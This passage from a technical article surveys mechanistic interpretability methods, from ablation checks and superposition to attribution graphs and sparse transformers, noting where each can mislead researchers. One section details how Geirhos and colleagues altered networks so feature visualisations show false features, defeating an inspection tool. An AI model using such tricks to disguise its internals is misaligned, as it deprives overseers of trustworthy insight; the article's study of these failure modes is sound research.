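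The scores are also somewhat inflated. Young and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best match with the known answer, which would be impossible with real data. They also didn't score whether the hidden neurons appeared in the right order across the layers, although they report that such errors were very rare.

### Does the network use the pattern?

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps: breaking the network into parts, describing what they do and testing the descriptions. If a description fails its test, researchers have to improve it or divide the network differently. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to predict a network's behaviour or achieve other practical goals with it. By this standard, an interpretation of a drawing should lead to a prediction that could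 be wrong.

The exclusive-or network drawn earlier is small enough to show how this works. Its output is h1 − 2·h2, and the drawing suggests that h2 cancels the output when both inputs are 1. If so, removing h2 should change the output only when both inputs are 1, and weakening its outgoing weight from −2 to −1 should turn the network into an ordinary "or".

| x1 | x2 | Original output | Output without h2 | Output with the weight at −1 |
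|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Both predictions are correct. They are more informative than a prediction that the network will get worse, because they specify which outputs will change and how. Removing almost any important part makes a network worse, so a drop in accuracy is weak evidence of what the part does. It also helps to remove other neurons with weights of a similar size and check that this has a different effect. Mossakowski and Mańdziuk reported no such test of their finesse explanation, so it remains a hypothesis.

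Removing a neuron may not change the output even though the network uses that neuron. Suppose two neurons both equal 1 when a feature is present, and the output is min(1, h1 + h2). Removing either neuron leaves the output at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0. So when several neurons show the same pattern, researchers should remove them together as well as one at a time.

Setting a neuron's activation to zero can also wrongly suggest that the neuron carries information about the input. If its activation is 5 for every input, it carries no such information, but setting it to zero may still change every output. Replacing the activation with its average avoids this error, because the average is also 5 and the outputs stay the same.

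Editing activations along a chosen direction has a less obvious weakness. Imagine a layer with two neurons, a and b. Neuron a is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, but later layers ignore it. Neuron b affects the output, but is zero for every real image. A researcher now takes the activations for a cat, (1, 0), and replaces their component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with the component for a dog, (−1, 0):

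(1, 0) − ½(1, 1) − ½(1, 1) = (0, −1)

The edit changes b from 0 to −1, which changes the output. The researcher might conclude that the network uses the diagonal direction to tell cats from dogs, although on real images the later layers receive no such information from this layer.

Researchers disagree about how serious this kind of problem is. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), by Makelov and colleagues, warns that such edits can create "interpretability illusions". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under that paper's definition. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their method, though they credit the examples with advancing the field. In the cats and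 dogs example, a simple precaution would be to compare the edited activations with those for real images. No real image produces (0, −1), so the result of the edit is weak evidence of how the network normally works.

### Can a feature visualisation be trusted?

The same question arises for the images that researchers use to label hidden neurons. To build their networks with misleading visualisations, Geirhos and colleagues began with a neuron F that responds to feathers and a neuron D that responds to doughnuts. They then added a small classifier E, which outputs 1 for a natural image and 0 for a feature visualisation. With a large constant k, the circuit works like this:

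A = max(0, D − k·E) + max(0, F − k·(1 − E))

For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is zero and A equals F. For a feature visualisation, E is 0, so the second term is zero and A equals D. Neuron A therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its feature visualisation shows a doughnut.

Geirhos and colleagues added such circuits to the whole last layer of InceptionV1, so that each neuron's visualisation was that of another neuron. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 69.1% to 68.7% because the classifier occasionally made a mistake. Another method replaced the classifier with extra neurons that stay at zero for natural images but respond to the much stronger activations that feature visualisations produce. In one layer of ResNet-50, this gave all 512 units nearly identical visualisations without changing the network's accuracy.

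This requires someone to alter the network on purpose, which Geirhos and colleagues consider rarely plausible. Their test of unaltered networks is more relevant to ordinary research. If a feature visualisation for "cat" shows what the network responds to in photographs of cats, it should activate much the same neurons in every layer as those photographs do. They measured how similar the activations were for two photographs of the same class, for two photographs of different classes, and for a visualisation and a photograph. The network processed the visualisations largely along different paths from the photographs.

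They conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images, but still consider them useful for studying hidden neurons. This conclusion has less effect on labels backed by other evidence, such as "curve detector".

Even a reliable image is useful only if people can interpret it. Geirhos and colleagues cite several earlier studies, including work by Borowski and by Zimmermann, as evidence that people often struggle to make sense of feature visualisations. One way to measure this is to show people a neuron's visualisation and two photographs, and ask which photograph activates the neuron more strongly. People who guess will be right about half the time. Instead of the visualisation, a second group could see other photographs that strongly activate the neuron. If this group did just as well, the visualisation would add little to what people can learn from ordinary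 examples.

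## Why does looking fail for large networks, and what replaces it?

The checks described above start from a pattern that someone has already seen, but patterns are hard to see in a large network. A 3840 by 2160 screen has about 8.3 million pixels. At one pixel per weight, the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million weights, fills 15 screens. A model with a trillion weights fills about 120,000 screens, and a viewer who spent one second on each would need more than 33 hours to view them all.

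One pixel is also too small to show a pattern of connections. On a 27-inch screen of this kind, a pixel is about 0.16 mm wide. From 60 cm away, it covers about 0.9 arcminutes, and people with normal eyesight can only just separate details one arcminute apart, so neighbouring weights would blur together. If each weight gets a more readable square of 10 by 10 pixels, GPT-2 fills 1,500 screens, and a trillion weights take about 140 days to view at one screen a second.

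In the smallest GPT-2, a picture of one hidden neuron's incoming weights would be hard to interpret however long a viewer looked at it. Size alone is not the obstacle, because a viewer could study one neuron at a time, and each hidden neuron has only 768 incoming weights, which fit easily on a screen.

### Three features in two neurons

The neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars is polysemantic: it responds to several unrelated things. Such neurons seem to be the norm in large language models. Elhage, Hume and colleagues write in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that neurons in these models rarely correspond to a single clean feature. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

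A possible explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, as overlapping directions. The smallest useful example has three features and two neurons. Each feature has a direction, and the directions are 120 degrees apart:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 1 | 0 |
| Feature B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Feature C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the two activations by the feature's direction, adds the products and applies a rectifier. If only B is present, the activations are (−0.5, 0.87). The sum for B is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, and the sums for A and C are both −0.5, which the rectifier turns into zero. The network recovers the right answer, but this stops working when several features are present at once:

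| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Superposition therefore suits rare features. If three features each appear independently in 1% of inputs, two or more appear together in only 0.03% of inputs. If each appears in half of the inputs, two or more appear together in half of them.

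Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements. They trained small networks to store five artificial features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, a network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. Larger layers have much more room, because the number of almost perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear which of their results carry over to real networks.

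Superposition makes a drawing of weights misleading. In the example with three features, a later neuron that detects B has a weight of −0.5 from neuron 1 and 0.87 from neuron 2. Someone who had labelled neuron 1 "A", because A activates it most strongly, would conclude that the later neuron mainly detects something else, along with the absence of A. Neither weight on its own is specific to B.

A network can have polysemantic neurons without using superposition. For example, in a layer with two neurons, two features could lie along the diagonals (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both features would then affect both neurons, even though the layer has enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

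### Axes that need not mean anything

Every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to a running list of activations called the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues explain that there is no reason to expect a single entry in this list to have a meaning of its own. A hidden neuron applies an activation function to its own total, which encourages features to line up with neurons during training, but the separate entries of the residual stream do not go through such a function.

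If a stream has two entries, (1, 0), and a neuron reads them with weights of 2 and 0, the neuron's total is 2. Rotating both lists by 45 degrees changes the stream to (0.71, 0.71) and the weights to 1.41 and 1.41, but the total is still 2. Someone could apply the same rotation to every part of a transformer that writes to the stream or reads from it, with small adjustments for the steps that rescale the activations. The outputs would stay the same, but every heat map of these weights would change. Because a rotation can have any angle, the network has infinitely many equivalent drawings, compared with the large but finite number that come from swapping hidden neurons.

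A PCA plot keeps its shape under such a rotation because the distances between the points stay the same. A projection of the residual stream can therefore show the weekdays in a circle even if no single entry of the residual stream stands for a weekday.

### Small weights and changing connections

Drawing only the largest weights can leave out most of what affects a neuron. Suppose a neuron has ten weights of 3 and 10,000 weights of 0.01, and every input is 1. The large weights contribute 30 and the small ones 100, so a drawing of the ten largest accounts for less than a quarter of the total. The small contributions add up to 100 only because they all have the same sign. With random signs they would mostly cancel, and their sum would typically have a magnitude of about 1.

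*Visualizing Weights* suggests taking small weights seriously because neurons can be polysemantic. If a feature is a direction of length 1 spread evenly over 10,000 neurons, its entry for each neuron has size 0.01. Each connection then looks negligible, although together they carry the whole feature.

Attention makes the strength of a connection depend on the input, a difficulty that the networks in the earlier examples don't have. For each token, an attention head calculates what share of its information to take from each earlier token, and these shares multiply the head's fixed weights. If a fixed weight is 2 and the share is 90%, the effective weight is 1.8. With another input, the share might be 5%, making the effective weight 0.1.

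*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". A model can predict "Sally" with an induction head, which looks for the token that followed the same word earlier. If the text had mentioned Aunt Rosa, the same head would have found "Rosa". A drawing of the weights can't contain a line from "Aunt" to "Sally", because the connection exists only while the model processes this text.

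One can instead draw the attention shares for a particular text, but Sharkey and colleagues cite research showing that such pictures can often mislead. They add that attention heads can be polysemantic too.

### Drawing only the largest weights

Programs for inspecting large networks draw only part of the network at a time. *iNNspector* (Spinner, Fürst and El-Assady, 2024) describes a program that helps developers find faults in networks. The user starts with a diagram of the layers and double-clicks a layer to see its neurons and connections. The program draws lines for the k largest weights, and the user sets k with a slider. It shows only neurons that have at least one of these lines, or whose average activation for the selected classes is among the ten highest or ten lowest.

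This keeps the drawing readable for a layer of any size, but the drawing shows a smaller share of the weights as the layer grows. In a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 neurons, 100 lines would show 0.004% of the weights. Spinner and colleagues partly make up for the missing neurons with a separate grid that shows each neuron's activation for each class.

The program can also help users decide where to look by colouring each layer according to statistics such as the variance and skew of its weights. These colours would reveal a layer with a few extreme weights, but not an unusual arrangement of ordinary weights.

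### Replacing neurons with learned features

A feature dictionary deals with polysemantic neurons by making the points in a drawing stand for features instead of neurons. The sparse autoencoders that Gorton used on InceptionV1 learn such dictionaries. In the example with three features, the dictionary would contain the three directions, and the activations (−0.5, 0.87) would become "B, with strength 1". According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), by mid-2024 researchers could extract features this way from models with billions of weights.

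An autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a model but not how one feature leads to another. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the model's layers of hidden neurons. Its features a read the residual stream x at one layer:

a = JumpReLU(W · x)

W contains the features' incoming weights. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The active features contribute to the imitated output of that layer and of every later one. Training reduces the difference between the imitated and real outputs, and penalises active features so that few are active at a time.

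The researchers trained transcoders for an 18-layer test model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. These are the results for the largest ones:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the dictionary | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average number active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

The 18-layer model's transcoder is far from an exact imitation of the hidden neurons. When the researchers replaced the neurons with it, the most likely next token stayed the same in 50% of cases, though the test excluded easy cases by using only tokens that the original model had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

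A dictionary of thirty million features has about 450 trillion pairs of features, so a drawing with one pixel for each pair would be hundreds of times larger than a drawing of a trillion weights. A dictionary still helps because only a few hundred features are active at any token.

Many of the connections between features are also meaningless. Ameisen and colleagues looked at a feature that promotes the names of games and found that many of its largest weights connected it to features with no clear relation to games. Millions of features share the residual stream, so their directions overlap, and two features that are never active together can have a large weight between them, which the researchers call interference.

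Multiplying each weight by the sending feature's average activation filtered out much of the interference. The average counted cases more heavily when the receiving feature was strongly active. A weight of 8 from a feature that is never active at the same time then counts as zero, while a weight of 0.5 from a feature with an average activation of 10 counts as 5. Many more of the top connections now made sense. However, some extremely small weights also moved to the top of the list, so the original size of a weight had been a poor guide for both large and small weights. The method can also miss inhibition. If one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together, and their connection disappears from the list.

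The weights between features were easier to read within a narrow task. For additions of two numbers below 100, the researchers kept only the features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 possible problems. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 fed into features for answers that end in 5.

### Attribution graphs

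For most other behaviour, Ameisen and colleagues give up on a general picture of the weights and explain one output at a time. They do this with an attribution graph, which they make and test in several steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt and choose the output token to explain.
2. Hold the attention shares and the rescaling factors at their values from this run, so that the direct effect of one feature on another becomes a simple product.
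3. Draw a node for each active feature at each token, for each input token and for the likely outputs. Add "error nodes" for the activity that the transcoder fails to reproduce.
4. Connect the nodes with lines whose strength is the sending feature's activation times the weight.
5. Remove the nodes and lines that contribute least to the output.
6. Label the features by reading texts that activate them, and combine similar features into groups called supernodes.
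7. Change some of the features in the original model and check whether the effects agree with the graph.

A line's strength is the same kind of contribution as those in the table for the neuron with four inputs. If the attention shares are held fixed, a feature's total before JumpReLU is the sum of the strengths of the lines leading into it.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph had a path from features for Dallas to features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote the answer, Austin. It also had a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features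 with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". These results are strong evidence that the model used the intermediate step of identifying the state.

People still read these graphs by eye, and the graphs are large. Even a short prompt can produce millions of lines. After pruning, a graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of lines. Ameisen and colleagues give figures for an example in which the model completes an acronym. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features and tokens in the graph, as opposed to error nodes and pruned nodes:

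| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (the default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

A reader can take in 27 nodes much more easily than 236, but the smaller version omits about two fifths of the input. The published diagrams are simpler still, showing only a few supernodes, which are groups of features that the researchers choose by hand. They tried automatic methods, but none could produce all the groupings they needed.

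Anthropic estimated that a person also needed a few hours to understand the circuits in a graph for a prompt of only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Since May 2025, researchers outside Anthropic have also been able to make such graphs. The company's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for models with public weights and an interactive viewer on the website Neuronpedia.

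### What the graphs leave out

Fixing the attention shares simplifies the calculations, but it also means the graph can't explain why the model attended to a particular token. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traced the answer "B" mainly to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that information affected the answer through attention. The researchers had to search by hand to find features that mark the correct option. For some prompts, this limitation made the graphs "essentially useless". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention to the graphs, based on pairs of interacting features.

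Error nodes hide other parts of the computation. In one test, a user asked for malicious software in a message with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what led to the refusal. The method works less well on unusual prompts because the transcoder learned from more ordinary text.

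The graphs also show only active features, but inactive features can matter too. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for declining to answer a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answers when it should decline, a researcher has to find out what kept the declining features inactive. Ameisen and colleagues did so by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. Without such a comparison, they would have had to search among tens of millions of inactive features.

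Finally, a graph describes the transcoder's version of the computation, which may differ from the model's own. The researchers compared the influence of one feature on another in the graphs with the effect of ablating the first feature in the model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. They also made the same changes in the model and in its replacement. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so a short path in a graph is easier to trust than a long one.

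### Looking at the features themselves

Labels also cause mistakes, and a good drawing can help. Ameisen and colleagues drew each addition feature's activation as a grid, with the first number along one side and the second along the other. A diagonal stripe means the feature responds to a particular sum, and a regular lattice of points means it responds to particular last digits.

These drawings exposed errors in labels based only on examples of text. The researchers had labeled one feature as responding to any sum ending in 5, but it was for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. The grid shows the difference, because a feature for any sum ending in 5 would also respond to 7 + 8. The grid works so well because it covers every problem in the task. No comparable drawing can cover every text that might activate a feature for refusing requests, and the researchers expect their labels for such features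 to be less precise.

### AI systems as readers

Much of the work in 2026 tries to automate the reading of graphs. *ADAG* (2026) describes current interpretation as ad hoc and laborious for researchers. Its method records which inputs drive each feature and which outputs the feature promotes, then groups features with similar records into supernodes. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates labelling features, which is slow to do by hand.

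*Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* reports scores for a similar approach. Its program tests features on prompts that vary a concept, such as the state or its capital, and groups the features by how they respond. On two circuits for naming capitals, the simplified graphs had an average completeness of 0.83. They scored 0.53 on a stricter measure, which counts only influence that can be traced back to the input tokens. Both scores measure how much of the computation the selected features cover, not whether the labels are right, so swapping the labels of two groups would not change either score.

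To score the explanations themselves, researchers need to know the right answer. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that a language model may have memorised the explanations that experts have published. The paper therefore tests its agent on circuits derived from known programs, much as Young and colleagues planted pictures in their artificial data. The problem remains for circuits that arise through ordinary training. The paper also observes that programs increasingly find the important connections automatically, but explaining them still largely requires people.

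A more direct substitute for looking is to give a language model the weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) does this with small image classifiers. One of its prompts contains, as text, all 124,098 trained weights and biases of a network with six outputs. The language model has to describe the images the network was trained on and quote the weights that support its answer. A version for networks with ten outputs includes a warning that several data sets share this number of classes and the same image size, so the language model cannot identify the data from these facts alone.

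That warning matters because a good guess could come from the network's design rather than its weights. One could test this by shuffling the weights within each layer and asking the language model again. If its answers were just as accurate, it could not have relied on how the weights were arranged.

Size is an obstacle for an AI reader too. At six characters per weight, the prompt for a network with about 125,000 weights contains about 750,000 characters. The smallest GPT-2 has about 1,000 times as many weights.

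No accepted figure seems to exist yet for how accurately AI systems read weights or graphs in place of people. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable. They made that comparison in early 2025, and AI models have improved so much since then that the finding may no longer hold.

### Finding a mechanism and certifying a model

The best argument for still looking at large models is that it can reveal things nobody thought to test. When Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets, they expected it to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. The graph showed features for possible rhymes, such as "rabbit" and "habit", at the line break before the line. When they changed these features, the probabilities for the last word changed as predicted. The experiment provided the evidence,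 but without the graph they would have had little reason to intervene at the line break.

A single clear case is enough to show that a mechanism exists, but certifying that a model is safe is much harder because it means ruling out dangerous mechanisms on all inputs. Lindsey and colleagues present their examples as existence proofs and acknowledge that the sample is biased, limited to what their tools can show. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that most successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. The causes of failure in AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps in realistic settings, remain largely unknown. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of this research.

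At the present speed, reading more graphs would not solve the problem. Suppose a model behaves dangerously on one prompt in a million, and a researcher spends three hours on each of 1,000 randomly chosen prompts. This would take about a year and a half of full-time work, with a 0.1% chance that the sample included a dangerous case. Even if it included one, the graph for that case might consist mostly of error nodes, like the graph for the scrambled request.

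## Can a network be trained so that its drawing is readable?

Researchers can change a network so that an ordinary drawing of its weights is easier to read, whereas attribution graphs leave the network as it is and build a simpler description of it. Many different sets of weights perform a task about equally well, and standard training does not select for those that people can follow. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the usual result as "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher". Researchers have tried removing most of the connections, penalising long ones, and using a kind of layer whose weights they can analyse exactly.

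### Removing most of the connections

Pruning is the simplest way to make a sparse network. After ordinary training, a program sets the smallest weights to zero and often trains the network a little more so the remaining weights can adjust.

Another way is to add a penalty to the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Weight decay penalises the square of each weight, λw², which pulls the weight towards zero with a strength of 2λw. The pull weakens as the weight shrinks, so few weights reach exactly zero. An L1 penalty, λ|w|, pulls with the same strength λ at any size, which is 50 times the pull of weight decay on a weight of 0.01. A weight that contributes little to the predictions can therefore shrink to zero.

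An early project used sparsity to draw all the calculations in a small digit classifier and in a network that plays Cartpole, a game of balancing a pole on a moving cart. Earlier work had shown that programs can often remove well over 95% of a network's weights with little loss of accuracy. Most of the digit network's remaining weights were in the first layer, and the researchers drew these weights as pictures. The drawing showed that the score for the digit 2 was −2.39 for every image, so the network answered 2 only when every other digit scored lower. Because these drawings include every calculation, they quickly become too complicated for larger networks.

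### A transformer with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models to have very few connections. The models are similar in design to GPT-2 and learned from Python code. After each training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the others to zero. Nearly all the weights were nonzero at first, and the number kept usually fell over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The researchers also limited the activations, typically keeping the largest quarter at each point in the network.

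The limit on weights helps with two of the problems of large networks. The first is that individual entries of the residual stream need not mean anything. A rotation can turn one connection into two without affecting the output, as in the earlier example, so a limit on connections favours the version in which a single entry carries the information. The second is superposition. If a feature is spread over 10,000 neurons, a later neuron needs 10,000 connections to read it fully, which is too many for a sparse model.

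Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. To find the circuit for a task, another program learns which of the model's nodes it can remove. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one entry of the residual stream. The program replaces each removed node's activation with its average over the training data. It looks for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, at which the model typically gives the right answer a probability of about 86%.

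One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections:

1. In an early layer, one neuron is positive for both kinds of opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second neuron to the end of the string.
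3. A positive value favours a closing double mark, and a negative value favours a single one.

The two neurons and the attention channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so the researchers are optimistic that someone could find this circuit without knowing the task in advance.

A second circuit closes lists with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and another head checks whether the average is above a threshold. This suggests a way to make the model fail. The next table uses invented numbers, with a signal of 1 for each opening bracket and a threshold of 0.15:

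| List | Opening brackets | Tokens so far | Average | Closing brackets predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, flat | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One |
| Short, nested | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two |
| Long, nested | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues found that the complete model did fail on long nested lists. They could also make it close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list. Their reading of the circuit implied both failures, which is good evidence that it is right. However, the bracket circuit's channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers think the circuit would be hard to trace without knowing the task. They interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

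Across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model had about 16 times fewer connections than circuits in a dense model with a similar loss on the training data. Part of this difference comes from measuring size by counting connections. If 20 nodes feed into 20 others, a dense network has 400 connections between them, but a sparse one may have only a few. Counting nodes avoids this problem. Drori (2026) did this for three language tasks in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*. The sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of the tasks. On the third, only some did, and the difference was smaller.

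### Small circuits that mislead

Drori also found that the pruning program can produce a circuit that the model doesn't use. In one test, the circuit had to predict "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. The model had no reason to learn this nonsense rule, but a circuit of about 30 nodes followed it with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes. A program choosing among thousands of nodes can find a combination that happens to give the desired answer, much as a search for a projection can find one that separates random groups.

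In another test, the model completed sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her". Drori pruned the model using only sentences that paired a man with a woman. A circuit can complete these by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. He then tried sentences with two men or two women, where only the first method works. The original model still completed 81% of these correctly, but many of the pruned circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero because they used the second method, which the original model did not rely on.

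Drori blames the pruning and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. He also set removed nodes to zero instead of to their average, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. Gao and colleagues partly guarded against the problem by showing that removing only the circuit's nodes from the full model severely damaged its performance on the tasks. They acknowledge that their circuits don't pass the strictest tests.

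Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study single weights without choosing a task. They set one weight to zero, find where in a text the model's predictions change most, and ask a language model to write a rule describing those places. For example, one weight in a model trained on stories mattered near words such as "called" and "shouted".

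They then test the rule on new text. Suppose that removing the weight raises the loss from 2.00 to 2.10. Restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.01, which undoes 90% of the damage. Restoring it only where the rule does not apply lowers the loss to 2.08, which undoes 20%. The score is the smaller of 0.90 and 1 − 0.20, which is 0.80, above the pass mark of 0.75. A rule also fails if it applies to more than half of the text, because readers would learn little from it about the weight.

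The next table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed. The last column counts only weights whose average score over ten more pieces of text was reliably high.

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Passed reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

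The two models trained on stories have the same design, so comparing them gives the clearest evidence that sparsity helps. But even in the sparse models, at most 15% of the nonzero weights have a short description that passes reliably. The share rises to roughly a quarter among weights whose removal has a large effect.

Sparsity doesn't guarantee readability in image networks either. In one comparison, circuits in sparse classifiers had about 2.5 times fewer connections than those in dense ones, but a similar or larger share of their nodes was active, and individual neurons were no more selective.

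### What sparse training costs

Gao and colleagues estimate that their models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power to train and run than dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, so scattered zeros save little time. Training also has to calculate updates for the weights that are currently zero, because any of them might become large enough to keep. One of the researchers calls this "a terrible cost" in an online comment, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, and explains that they accept it because zeros are a straightforward way to rule out interference weights, the meaningless connections that clutter feature dictionaries.

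Sparsity also makes predictions worse. For a model with a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but raised the loss. Adding more neurons while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved both, since each neuron then had fewer connections. But the researchers could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, fewer than the smallest GPT-2 has. A year later, Barez and colleagues still describe this problem as unsolved.

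### Giving neurons a position

A drawing of a sparse network has few lines, but they can still look tangled if the neurons are in an unhelpful order. *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) introduced brain-inspired modular training (BIMT), which gives every neuron a position and penalizes long connections. The penalty is modeled on the brain, where a long connection takes up space, uses energy and delays signals.

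Each layer is a row of neurons, with positions x running from 0 to 1. The length of a connection between neurons j and k in neighbouring rows is

d = A·|xⱼ − xₖ| + y

where y is the distance between the rows and A sets the importance of sideways distance. The training loss is

loss = prediction error + λ·(sum of d·|w| over all connections + sum of y·|b| over all biases)

For their experiments with formulas, Liu and colleagues used A = 2, y = 0.1 and, for the middle part of training, λ = 0.01. Here is what two connections with the same weight would cost:

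| | Sideways distance | Length d | Weight | Cost, λ·d·\|w\| |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short connection | 0 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.0015 |
| Long connection | 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.0255 |

If removing either connection would raise the prediction error by 0.01, the sum of error and penalty is lowest when the network keeps the short one and loses the long one. With A = 0, the two penalties would be equal, and the method would be ordinary L1 regularization.

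Training changes weights gradually, so it can get stuck with two useful neurons in the wrong places. To avoid this, a program regularly tries swapping neurons that have the largest weights with others in the same layer, and makes the swap that shortens the connections most. Each neuron's connections move with it, so the network's output stays the same. The result resembles sorting the rows and columns of a weight matrix, except that the weights can keep adapting to the new order.

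The drawings revealed the structure of several formulas. One network had to compute two outputs from four inputs:

- y₁ = x₂² + sin(πx₄)
- y₂ = (x₁ + x₃)³

After training on two formulas, one network had split into two separate parts, one for each formula. Another network learned √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²). Its third hidden layer had only one active neuron, whose activation closely followed the sum under the square root.

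Liu and colleagues also trained a network on addition modulo 59. It split into three modules, two of which represented the numbers as circles that were visible without PCA. Removing one module lowered accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%, depending on the module. The researchers compare this to majority voting, but the drops fit better with the explanation of modular addition given earlier, in which the network has to combine several circles. If three modules were voting for the same answer, the remaining two should still have been right.

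For handwritten digits, the neurons were arranged in flat sheets stacked in three dimensions. Training removed the connections from edge pixels that are always blank, so the drawing no longer contained large but useless weights there. Accuracy fell from 98.5% to 98.0%. Performance worsened relatively more for some formulas. The loss for the square root rose about elevenfold, from 0.00012 to 0.0013, although the predictions remained close.

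The arrangement of modules in these drawings depends partly on chance, since networks trained on modular addition formed different patterns of modules from different random starting weights. Even changing the starting weights by about one millionth altered the connections between the last hidden layer and the output, although the modules mostly stayed in the same positions. Liu and colleagues draw every weight, but the lines for small weights are too thin to see, so a network can look sparser than it is. They trained their networks on a laptop processor in at most two hours and do not know whether the method works on a large scale.

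### Layers that can be taken apart exactly

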